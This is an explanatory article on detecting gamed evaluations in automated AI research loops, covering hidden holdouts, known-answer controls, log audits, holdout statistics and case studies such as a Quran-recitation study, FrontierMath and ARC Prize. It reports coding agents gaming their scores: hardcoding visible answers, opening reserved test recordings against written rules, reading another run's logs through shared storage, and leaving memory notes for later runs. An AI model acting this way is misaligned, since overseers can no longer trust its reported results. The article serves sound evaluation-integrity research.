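# Hidden holdouts, negative controls and log audits for detecting gamed evaluations in AI research

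## Why a rising score need not mean better research

In automated AI research, software agents, usually built on large language models, propose changes to a program or a model, run experiments to test them, and decide which ones to keep. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score that guides this search. It can be a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule), a test suite, a grading script, a second language model acting as judge, or a panel of people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found the same bottleneck in every branch of the field, which is how far anyone can rely on the evaluator. The survey defines "better" as better according to some evaluator.

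After hundreds of rounds, a score may have risen because the research improved or because the system has fitted itself to these particular tasks and this particular grader. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. To help distinguish the two, they can keep some test data hidden from the system, run cases whose correct answer they know in advance, and read the record of what the agent did.

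### One cycle of the loop

The research policy is the part of the system that decides what to try next. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The research loop is the repeated cycle in which the policy proposes a change, the evaluator scores it, and the change is kept or discarded.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, made the loop popular in March 2026 with *autoresearch*, a small open-source project. It has three main files. Nobody edits prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and evaluation code. The agent may change anything in train.py, which holds a small language model and its training procedure. A human writes the instructions in program.md.

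The agent begins each cycle by editing train.py, for example by changing the learning rate or adding a layer, and then trains the model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent commits the edit and builds on it if the figure fell, and rolls the file back if it rose. The cycle repeats about 12 times an hour, or 100 times a night.

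*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run in which an agent performed 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Karpathy claimed that a swarm of agents can do this for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

Many loops also keep a record of earlier attempts. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the agents read past hypotheses, code changes, scores and crashes before each new proposal. So the score determines which changes are kept and also influences later proposals.

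A promotion is a decision to keep a change and continue from it. It is a false promotion if the change brings no real improvement. The visible set is the tasks or data whose scores the policy receives during the search. A hidden holdout is a set of tasks or data that the policy never receives scores from and that nobody steering the policy looks at.

### Splits, standard errors and p-values

Machine learning researchers have long dealt with this problem by dividing their data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, researchers compare versions on the development (or validation) set, and they use the test set once, at the end. The winning version's development score tends to be too high because researchers used that score to pick the winner. The test score avoids this bias as long as nobody uses it to pick anything.

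*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a loop for developing medical models, with a separate closing phase that runs the test set after the last edit. *MAGNET* (2026), by contrast, uses one evaluation set to diagnose errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper warns that the chosen model may become specialized to that set, and recommends a separate test set for final reporting.

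Even an untouched test set gives a noisy result, since it is only a sample of the tasks anyone cares about. For a pass rate, the usual measure of the noise is the standard error of a proportion:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. At 80% on 400 tasks, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the measured rate will fall within 4 points of the long-run rate about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

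A p-value is the probability that a change with no effect would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same tasks and disagree on 20 of them. If the change had no effect, the new version would have an even chance of winning each disagreement and would win 15 or more about 2% of the time, so 15 wins give a p-value of 0.02. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, the paired sign test, to vet promotions. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the change has no effect. The p-value is valid only if the data played no part in choosing what to test, and research loops routinely break that condition.

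### Where false gains come from

The simplest way for a score to rise without better research is to pick the luckiest of several candidates. Suppose the policy offers eight changes in a round, none of which has any effect, and the evaluator scores each with an independent error of 2 points. On average, the best of the eight will look almost 3 points better than the current version. Choosing the highest score creates this bias even though each individual score is unbiased.

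Repeated testing across rounds causes a similar problem. A loop that requires a p-value below 0.05 will still pass about five of every hundred worthless changes. Autoresearch uses a looser rule that counts any lower score as an improvement. If 700 experiments did nothing, and only independent noise between runs moved the score, the best score would still improve about six times. (The chance that the next result beats all k earlier ones is 1/(k + 1), and those chances add up to roughly six.) Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements, well above six, but the speed-up on a larger model is better evidence than either count that the changes helped.

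Sun and colleagues point out that both problems would arise even if every round used fresh data. Standard corrections for the number of tests deal with them. Adaptive reuse, which means testing later candidates on the same data whose earlier results shaped them, is harder to correct for. For example, if 100 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by coin toss, each will score close to 50%. If we then reverse the answers of every program that scored below half and let all 100 vote, the vote will be right about 60% of the time on these questions, but 50% of the time on new ones. This happens because each score carried a little information about the answers to the original questions, and the vote combined it. A research policy can do a weak version of this without any intent to cheat, by building on whatever scored well.

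Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a classifier of forest types for 200 rounds, reusing one evaluation set throughout. They then measured real improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Under the worst competing method, 20.7% of the changes promoted as improvements were not real improvements. Their own stricter method made no such false promotions, but it did not produce a better final system, finishing within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing methods.

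Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little harm when they told agents to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. But when they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An agent's data access and instructions may matter more than how often it checks its score.

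The remaining source is exploitation of the evaluator's errors, which the statistical framework above does not cover. Sun and colleagues define the true performance of a system A as V(A) = E[s(A, W)], its expected score on a randomly drawn task W under the scoring rule s. A promotion is false when V fails to rise. This definition suits their purpose, but a candidate that exploits a general bug in s also raises V. It will score well on fresh tasks as well as old ones, so a larger sample will not expose the exploit.

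*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The benchmark times each kernel in isolation on one fixed input, so an agent can score well with a kernel that breaks or slows down outside that test.

Evaluation gaming means getting credit from an evaluator without doing what its designers meant it to measure. Freezing the evaluator does not prevent it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents ran the same loop on Quran recitation data with a read-only metric, which left memorizing the visible answers as the only available exploit. One agent hardcoded answers in all three of its runs, and the other did so in none of its three. Three runs per agent are too few to reliably estimate how often either would do so elsewhere.

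### The proxy gap

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, give the distance between score and quality a formal definition. For a task x and an output y,

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r* is the true value of the output and r̃ the reward that the evaluator assigns. They call Δ the proxy gap. With both quantities on the same scale, it is negative wherever the evaluator overpays. Reward hacking, in their sense, occurs when optimization moves a system towards outputs with a high r̃ while r* gets worse. In a research loop the milder case deserves attention as well, where the score climbs and r* stands still.

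Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between score and quality to the way an evaluator compresses many qualities into one number, so that very different outputs can receive the same score. In their example, a flawed grader cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument, and the search will favour whichever is easier to produce. Score and quality tend to rise together early on, but strong optimization then pushes the system towards unusual outputs. The evaluator's training data held few examples of such outputs, so the score becomes a poor guide to their quality.

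A research team can't measure r* directly, so it has to estimate the gap in pieces. One piece is the optimism gap, which is the improvement on the reused evaluation data minus the improvement on data nobody has used. The reported gain then splits as follows.

gain on reused data = true gain + evaluator's error in measuring the gain + optimism gap

Suppose a loop reports an improvement of 6 points. On fresh tasks with the same grader, the improvement is 4 points, and careful experts who inspect the work find a real improvement of only 1 point. The optimism gap is the 2-point difference between the reported score and the score on fresh tasks. The evaluator's error is the 3-point difference between the score on fresh tasks and the experts' assessment. A hidden holdout that uses the same grader reveals the optimism gap but not the evaluator's error.

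### Co-adaptation

Co-adaptation occurs when an evaluator and a research policy adjust to each other over repeated use, so that their agreement grows without a matching gain in the quality the evaluator is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues list it as one of three forces behind reward hacking, along with compression and strong optimization. They describe policies and evaluators as changing together, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". A blind spot is a kind of bad output that the evaluator cannot tell from a good one.

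A blind spot in the evaluator might persist because the policy drifts towards outputs that the evaluator scores highly. The people who maintain the evaluator then see mostly these outputs, and few cases where the evaluator and the policy disagree. Those cases would have led them to the fault, and without them they may well conclude that the evaluator is working.

Training on the scores fits the policy to the evaluator, but the evaluator also comes to fit the policy, mostly because people revise it. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers retrain reward models, rewrite rules, strengthen judges and add adversarial examples, then optimize the policy again against the updated version. Within one run of autoresearch, only the policy changes, because prepare.py is frozen. Between runs, though, a team that has seen the results may patch a rule or drop a task that seems broken.

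Repairs to an evaluation can each be reasonable and still together inflate the score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which has agents build benchmarks, observes that a low score on its own is weak evidence, because a broken task, an impossible requirement and a faulty grader all produce the same number. People therefore investigate failures, but nothing prompts them to check a pass that the grader awarded by mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects ten of the policy's answers on a 200-task benchmark and wrongly accepts ten others. If the team repairs only the wrongful rejections, the score rises by 5 points with no change in the system, and the policy can still exploit the ten lenient tasks. This rise is an example of evaluator drift, a change in scores caused by a change in the evaluator.

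*RTL-BenchMT* (2026) uses some agents to revise flawed cases in a benchmark for hardware-design code and others to reword the task descriptions without changing their meaning. A model that passes the original and fails the reworded version was probably relying on surface patterns. Scores can mislead even more when the evaluator is itself a model in training. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), more training data gave the research agent more chances to find weaknesses in the evaluator.

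### Contamination and honest specialization

Contamination can be mistaken for co-adaptation. It occurs when a benchmark's answers appear in the text a model learns from during pretraining, the long first phase of training. Contamination inflates the score before the loop has run once. It usually raises the scores of the starting and final versions by about the same amount, so comparing the two removes most of the effect. Co-adaptation starts with the first round and can grow with each later one. The two are harder to distinguish if the loop teaches a system to recall memorized answers more reliably. A holdout taken from the same public source may also be contaminated.

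Specialization is a real gain on a narrow task. Karpathy says openly that the five-minute budget makes his loop find the best model for the user's own machine, so results do not compare across machines. On fresh tasks of the same narrow kind, a specialized system keeps its advantage, while a system that fitted the visible set loses it. Detecting exploits of the grader requires a different grader, for the reason given above. Tests on other kinds of task measure how broadly an agent's ability extends. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports scores on outside benchmarks that range from machine-learning competitions to weather forecasting. A poor result on those would show that an agent is narrow, but it would not prove gaming.

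### What each check can detect

Any check makes errors. Its sensitivity is the share of real faults that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest cases that it correctly passes. Bertran and colleagues tested for overfitting by giving a fresh agent a very short description of a strategy, without the validation data, to see whether the gain would reappear. The test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%, so it wrongly flagged 9% of the honest checkpoints (its false-positive rate). That is good performance when a third of the cases are bad, but if only 10 of 1,000 were bad, the same rates would produce 10 correct alarms and about 89 false ones.

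Negative and positive controls are test cases with known answers. In a negative control, the correct result is no credit or no discovery, so any positive result reveals a fault. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) describes the purpose as ensuring that the measuring apparatus cannot produce a positive result by itself. A positive control contains a known real effect or a planted fault, which a working check must detect.

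An execution log is the time-ordered record of an agent's actions, tool calls, outputs and file changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) argues for examining the process because a final score does not show why an agent behaved as it did. The table matches these checks to the sources of false gain.

| Source of false gain | Hidden holdout | Controls with known answers | Log audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest of several candidates | Yes: luck does not repeat on fresh tasks | In part: shows how often a do-nothing change wins | Counts the candidates, cannot measure the luck |
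| Many tests | Yes | In part, in the same way | Counts the tests, including unreported ones |
| Adaptive reuse | Yes, while the holdout stays unused | Mostly no: a fixed control did not evolve with the scores | Shows what feedback reached the policy, not the inflation |
| Exploited evaluator errors | Memorized answers yes, faults in a shared grader no | Yes, for faults that someone thought to test | Yes for visible acts such as hardcoding, often no for plausible but wrong output |
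| Changes to the evaluator | Only if the holdout's own scoring stays fixed | Yes, if scores on unchanged controls move | Only if the log also covers edits to the evaluator |

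## Building a hidden holdout and keeping it hidden

A hidden holdout is only useful if its results are kept from everything that shapes the search, and moving files to another folder does not achieve that. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, calls a holdout "a promise about unavailable information". He had a language-model agent build SetScope, a program that identifies songs as the band Goose plays them in concert. The agent twice broke written rules about keeping test data separate.

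To build a holdout and keep it hidden, a team takes six steps in this order: it writes down the claim and the decision rule, lists the routes by which results could reach the research policy, splits off the holdout data, freezes it, hands it to a custodian, and sets when the custodian may open it.

### The claim and the decision rule

A usable claim is specific, for example that the final version repairs more bugs in Python projects than the starting version does, with the same grader and computing budget. The decision rule states in advance what the team will do with each result. For example, the team might adopt the new version if the hidden set shows a gain of at least 3 points with a p-value below 0.05, and look for overfitting if the visible gain exceeds the hidden gain by more than two standard errors. The rule should also cover crashed runs and tasks that time out, because a team that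 decides how to count them after seeing the scores can usually choose a method that favors the result it wants.

Meiklejohn argues that opening a holdout uses it up for the claim being tested, and for every later version that inherits a choice based on the result. Once he has tuned the song recognizer on a concert, he can no longer use that concert to confirm that it works. Starting a new branch of the code or asking a different agent to rerun the script doesn't change this. He could still use the concert to help test an unrelated program that removes crowd noise.

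### How results reach the policy

An agent can benefit from the hidden answers without reading them. The table lists the main ways this can happen and a way to prevent each one.

| Route | What can get through | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A hidden result, or just the news that a version passed | Score the hidden set outside the loop, after the search |
| Failure reports | Correct answers, or the names of failed hidden tasks | Show inputs and outputs for visible tasks, never the correct answers |
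| Shared files and repositories | Test data, old logs, another run's solution | Give each run a fresh workspace with no history |
| Agent memory and account settings | Notes that one run leaves for the next | Turn memory off, and inspect it after each run |
| Derived files | Thresholds or rankings that depend on hidden data | Record the sources of every generated file |
| The internet and the model's training data | Published copies of the tasks or their answers | Block network access and prefer tasks newer than the model |
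| Outside services | Tasks that a model provider stores | Sign a no-retention agreement or run the model locally |
| People | Lessons that a researcher takes from a hidden result | Keep hidden results from anyone who can still change the system |

Derived files are easy to overlook. A threshold computed from data that include the hidden set carries information about that set, even though it contains no test items. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes finding 1,120 generated files from two abandoned rounds of work in shared storage, after he had cleared both rounds out of the project folder. A later round had already loaded 131 of them while computing a cutoff. Removing them barely changed the cutoff. An integrity check had also passed when it should have failed, because it compared two values from the same contaminated calculation.

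Leaks through people are probably the hardest to prevent. Suppose a researcher learns from the holdout that the recognizer often confuses two songs, adds a feature for rhythm, and runs the holdout again. The hidden labels have now influenced the system, even though it never trained on them. The same happens if an agent reads the evaluation report and uses it to propose the next version.

Written instructions don't close any of these routes. The plan for Meiklejohn's second round of work reserved five songs (25 recordings in total) for one final test. The agent opened 22 of the 25 recordings while it was still choosing its method. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing blocked access to them.

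### Splitting the tasks

In the first round, Meiklejohn's agent trained a classifier to judge whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The agent made pairs of recordings and split the pairs at random into training and test sets. Although no pair appeared in both sets, the same performance could appear in one pair in training and a different pair in testing, so the classifier could score better by recognizing performances from its training data. Its reported score fell when Meiklejohn corrected the split.

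Items that share information have to go in the same set, visible or hidden, and the claim being tested determines which items those are. One concert may exist as a high-quality download, a stream capture and several compressed copies, all with different file contents. A claim about new performances requires keeping all copies of a performance together, while a claim about new concerts requires keeping all songs from a concert together, because they share the hall, the crowd and the recording equipment. In software research the unit might be a code repository, since bugs from one repository tend to involve the same functions and conventions. It's best to find near-duplicates by their content and group the items before assigning groups to the visible and hidden sets.

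If the team assigns groups to the visible and hidden sets at random, the sets will differ in little except whether the search used them. A drop from the visible score to the hidden one is then probably due to overfitting or chance, which makes a random split the easiest to interpret. However, contamination can inflate both scores because the two sets share a source.

A later-in-time split keeps the newest material hidden. A model can't have memorized answers that nobody had published when its training ended, and the split also tests whether a method still works as conditions change. But the later tasks may be harder or different, so a drop in score doesn't necessarily mean overfitting.

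A test set that other people build independently to measure the same ability can reveal a system's reliance on the format or habits of one benchmark's designers. For example, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzle games, which was the highest score at the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, the same model only tied statistically with Kimi K3 and the older Claude Fable 5. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it may have trained the model on similar puzzles, which would not require access to the test tasks. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so their raw scores aren't comparable, but the rankings are informative.

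A random split of groups is a sensible default for most research loops. A smaller independent set can then show how far the gain extends.

### Freezing, custody and opening

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The team should record a hash of the hidden tasks, their answers and the grading code before the search starts, and a hash of the candidate before scoring it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the study of Quran recitation data, hashed its data and evaluator in this way. If the answer file is short enough to guess, the team should add a secret random string before hashing so that outsiders can't test guesses against a published hash. Comparing hashes can reveal whether a file was changed but not whether anyone read it.

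The custodian should have no part in steering the search. They hold the only credentials for the hidden set, receive the frozen candidate, run the grader, and return the figures that the decision rule requires. They keep the list of failed tasks to themselves because it could guide the next round of development. In a small team, a colleague with a separate account can do the job, as long as neither the agent nor the person directing it can open the files alone.

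The simplest rule is to open the holdout once, after the search has ended and the team has frozen its candidate. Each further opening feeds information back and weakens the holdout. Meiklejohn's current procedure hides the labels while the system makes its predictions and joins the two only at scoring. It also creates a permanent record of which candidate received which data.

### How many tasks it takes

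Suppose the starting version passes 70% of the tasks on both sets. After the search, it passes 82% on the visible set and 76% on the hidden one. The gain is 12 points on the visible set and 6 on the hidden set, so the optimism gap is 6 points. Some of that could be chance. For two independent pass rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

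With 500 tasks in each set, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the same gap is about 1.0 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time.

A small holdout can easily miss real overfitting. If the true gap between visible and hidden scores is 6 points, a test at the usual 5% level will detect it about 65% of the time with 500 tasks in each set, and about 18% of the time with 100. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 720 tasks per set. Adding only visible tasks helps very little. With 500 visible tasks and 100 hidden ones, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors.

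The team will also want to know whether the 6-point gain on the hidden set is real. As in the paired sign test, the calculation depends on the tasks where the two versions disagree. If b out of n tasks went from fail to pass and c went from pass to fail, the standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If 50 of 500 hidden tasks improved and 20 got worse, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the gain is about 3.6 standard errors. So the search did find a real improvement on these tasks, although the gain in its visible score was twice as large.

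These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 500 tasks in each set are 50 groups of ten, such as ten bugs from each of 50 repositories, results within a group will tend to agree, so the set will contain less information than 500 independent tasks. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results in a group. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 500 tasks are worth about 180 independent ones and the 6-point gap is 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.3.

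### Two coding agents, with and without a holdout

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, from July 2026, compares the same two agents under both conditions. The task came from a messaging bot that checks people's memorization of the Quran. A program receives a speech-recognition transcript, works out which verses the person recited, and assigns each word to its verse. If the recording isn't a recitation, the program should decline to answer. Only four of the 258 recordings were not recitations. The score adds the error rates for detecting verses, assigning words and declining, so lower is better. A program that always declines scores 2.0.

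In the first study, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same instructions and three runs each, with a limit of one hour or 30 experiments per run. There was no hidden set, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program missed them. Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783, where lower is better, so by score alone Codex was about eleven times better.

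The researchers then counted the distinct verse numbers written into each final program, which was easy because every verse number in this dataset has six digits. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer.

The timing supports the same reading. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. At that point Codex was ahead, scoring 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's 0.062 to 0.088, but it was nowhere near ten times better. It gained most of its margin later, by adding special cases for the remaining failures. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two of its rows had inconsistent labels. Any score better than the answer key's should prompt an investigation.

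For the second study, the researchers put 151 recordings in the visible set and 107 in the hidden set and scored the final programs on the hidden set themselves. No Codex program contained a hardcoded verse number this time. The last column of the table leaves out the error for failing to decline.

| Run | Visible score | Hidden score | Hidden score without the declining error |
|---|---|---|---|
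| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The researchers wrote down three predictions before these runs. The first was that Codex would show a much larger gap between visible and hidden scores than Claude, and it did, averaging 0.231 against 0.052. But most of this difference comes from one recording. The hidden set had only two non-recitations, and Codex's second run failed to decline one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that component, the average gaps are nearly the same, at about 0.065 and 0.052. The second prediction was that the ranking on hidden data would narrow or reverse. Claude had the better average on the full score, but the difference was far from significant. The third, that every run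 would still easily beat the program that always declines, was correct.

Codex's programs transferred well to new recordings, although the first study had led the researchers to expect the opposite. On detecting verses and assigning words, Codex averaged 0.085 on the hidden set and Claude averaged 0.121 (lower is better). Codex's long effort to push the visible score towards zero seems to have been wasted, but it did no harm. The best run of each agent reached almost the same score, so the averages don't show which agent is better.

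Between the two studies, the researchers added a hidden set, removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the hidden set, and isolated the runs from one another. Because they made all four changes at once, the design can't show which one stopped the hardcoding. The paper acknowledges this and recommends an experiment that varies only what the agents know about the hidden set. Its conclusion is less careful and says that memorization vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure".

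The size of the gaps is also uncertain. A collaborator ran a third tool, Cursor, on the same setup, and in all three runs its programs scored better on the hidden set than on the visible one. The paper attributes this to early stopping, since Cursor ran only five to nine experiments. The hidden recordings could also have been easier, in which case the other agents overfitted by more than their gaps suggest. Scoring one ordinary program, like the 70% baseline in the example above, on both sets before the search would help distinguish these explanations.

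The hidden set was also hard to isolate. Early in the second study, the researchers started one Claude run in a folder where the test file was visible. A Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the first study's logs and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Claude twice saved notes in its long-term memory for "future runs on this repo", but no later run picked them up because the researchers never reused a folder path. No instruction had forbidden any of this. The researchers discarded and repeated the two exposed runs, and from then on gave each run a fresh copy of the workspace without history or test data.

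They drew five design rules from these failures:

1. Hold out evaluation data, have the experimenters score it, and report the gap for every run.
2. Keep correct answers out of failure reports.
3. Build each run's workspace so that it contains nothing from other runs, instead of telling the agent not to look.
4. Check the agent's own memory, settings and account data, which can carry information between runs.
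5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down hypotheses beforehand.

The team later used performance on the hidden set to choose the program for its live product. The paper acknowledges that the chosen program's score of 0.079 is therefore no longer independent of the selection.

### A holdout assembled after the search

Researchers can keep a test file out of the workspace by creating it only after the search is over. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, did this with economic forecasts. Shin's protocol uses the three-file layout of Karpathy's autoresearch and logs every attempt. The locked evaluator gives the agent's script only data from before the date of each forecast. A simple program can detect edits to any file other than that script and treat them as failed experiments.

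The agent's task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single, more accurate one. A plain average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. The evaluator scored each method on 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016, by its root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a forecasting error. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025, another 36 quarters, only after the searches had finished, and then scored the resulting methods on them.

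In the search period, all three methods had lower errors than the plain average, by 14%, 49% and 19%. In the holdout period, the first two methods' errors were still lower, by 5.5% and 19%, but the third's was 9% higher. Without the holdout, the third method would have looked better than the first. The third method probably did worse because of a blending step the agent had added. This step improved the method's score during the search, but an earlier variant without it roughly matched the plain average in the holdout period.

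The two surviving methods have p-values of 0.177 and 0.127 against the plain average, so the evidence that they are better is weak. Shin warns that 36 quarters give the test little power. The plain average's error almost doubled from the earlier period to the later one, mainly because of the pandemic quarters of 2020, so only comparisons within the same period make sense. Leaving out 2020 does not change which methods beat the average.

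A model can have learned about the holdout data in training even when the data is absent from the workspace. Shin used Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, whose training may have covered the European economy of 2017 to 2025. An agent with internet access could also download the figures. Shin therefore describes holdout results as "a guardrail rather than proof" and recommends cutting off internet access and restricting the agent's file permissions during the search.

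### Private sets at Epoch AI and ARC Prize

Large public benchmarks face the same custody problem, with companies in place of agents. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It has published only a few of the problems, but OpenAI has had access to most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

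Epoch AI planned to hold out 50 problems, giving OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to this plan and argued for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection is reasonable because a company that holds the questions could have its own experts solve them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the materials in training.

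Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later gave exact counts. OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself, which is much closer to what Romer wanted.

If OpenAI's models benefit from this access, they should do better on the problems the company holds. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. In Tier 4 it did worse on the problems OpenAI held, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same Tier 4 pattern for the older GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the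 problems OpenAI held and 50% of the rest.

These results give no sign that access raised the Tier 4 scores, but they can't rule it out, since the 20 withheld problems may be easier. Scores from other companies' models on the same two groups of problems would provide a baseline. Epoch AI has set different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems in its *FrontierMath* series. It sells access to the programs that check solutions and promises to offer that access uniformly, with no exclusive deals.

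ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, divides its hidden tasks by who might see them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention for that model. ARC Prize still accepts that some tasks may leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to either set.

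ARC Prize uses the private set for its competition, and only a small number of trusted parties can see it. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed standings on the semi-private set during the contest and chose the winners on the private set, so contestants could tune a program to the standings but not to the tasks that decided the prize. The entries ran without internet access, and contestants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

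ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, since models can already overfit to the public ones. This signal is weak near the top of the scale, where the gap has to shrink anyway. The comparison also depends on each set's difficulty. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize calibrated the sets to within about 1 percentage point of each other, and it accepts a new score from an outside submission if the public and semi-private results differ by at most 3 points. That limit is tight for sets of 120 tasks, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an honest submission could fail the check by chance. The limits are 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, whose public tasks are harder.

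### Flaws that both sets share

Keeping a holdout secret, even perfectly, doesn't correct errors in the grader. Suppose that in the 82% and 76% example the policy also finds a grader bug that adds 4 points on any set of tasks. The scores become 86% and 80%. The gap is still 6 points, but the gain on the hidden set appears to be 10 points when the real gain is 6.

Meiklejohn's project ran into this problem when the agent tried to detect improvisation. Its program treated the first and last ninety seconds of each track as composed and everything between as improvised. On a separate group of performances, it repeatedly mistook composed passages for improvisation. Meiklejohn found the fault by comparing the program's output with the music. A holdout scored by the same ninety-second rule would have contained the same mistake.

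FrontierMath had a similar problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Almost all of these problems had been private from the start. According to the notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged the errors. Secrecy may have delayed their discovery, because outside mathematicians could not check the problems. A team should therefore have independent experts review the hidden tasks and their answers before sealing them.

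## How many decisions one holdout can support

A team that opens its holdout once gets one trustworthy result, but a search that runs for hundreds of rounds may need several. The number it can get depends on the holdout's size and on how much information about the hidden answers each result leaks to the research policy.

### A vote among random guessers

In the earlier coin-tossing example, 100 programs guessed at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. After someone reversed the answers of every program that scored below half, the programs' vote scored about 60%. With 200 programs, the vote scores about 64%. The best single program scores only about 54% on average, because the standard error of one score is 1.6 points.

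The reversal gives each program an average accuracy of 51.3% on the original questions, because a coin-tosser's score typically lands a little over a point away from half. One such program is nearly worthless, but 200 of them make independent errors, and the vote adds up their small advantages. With k programs and n questions, the expected accuracy of the vote is approximately

accuracy = Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) )

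where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. For 200 programs and 1,000 questions, the square root is 0.357 and Φ gives 0.64.

| Programs | Best single program | Majority vote after reversals | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

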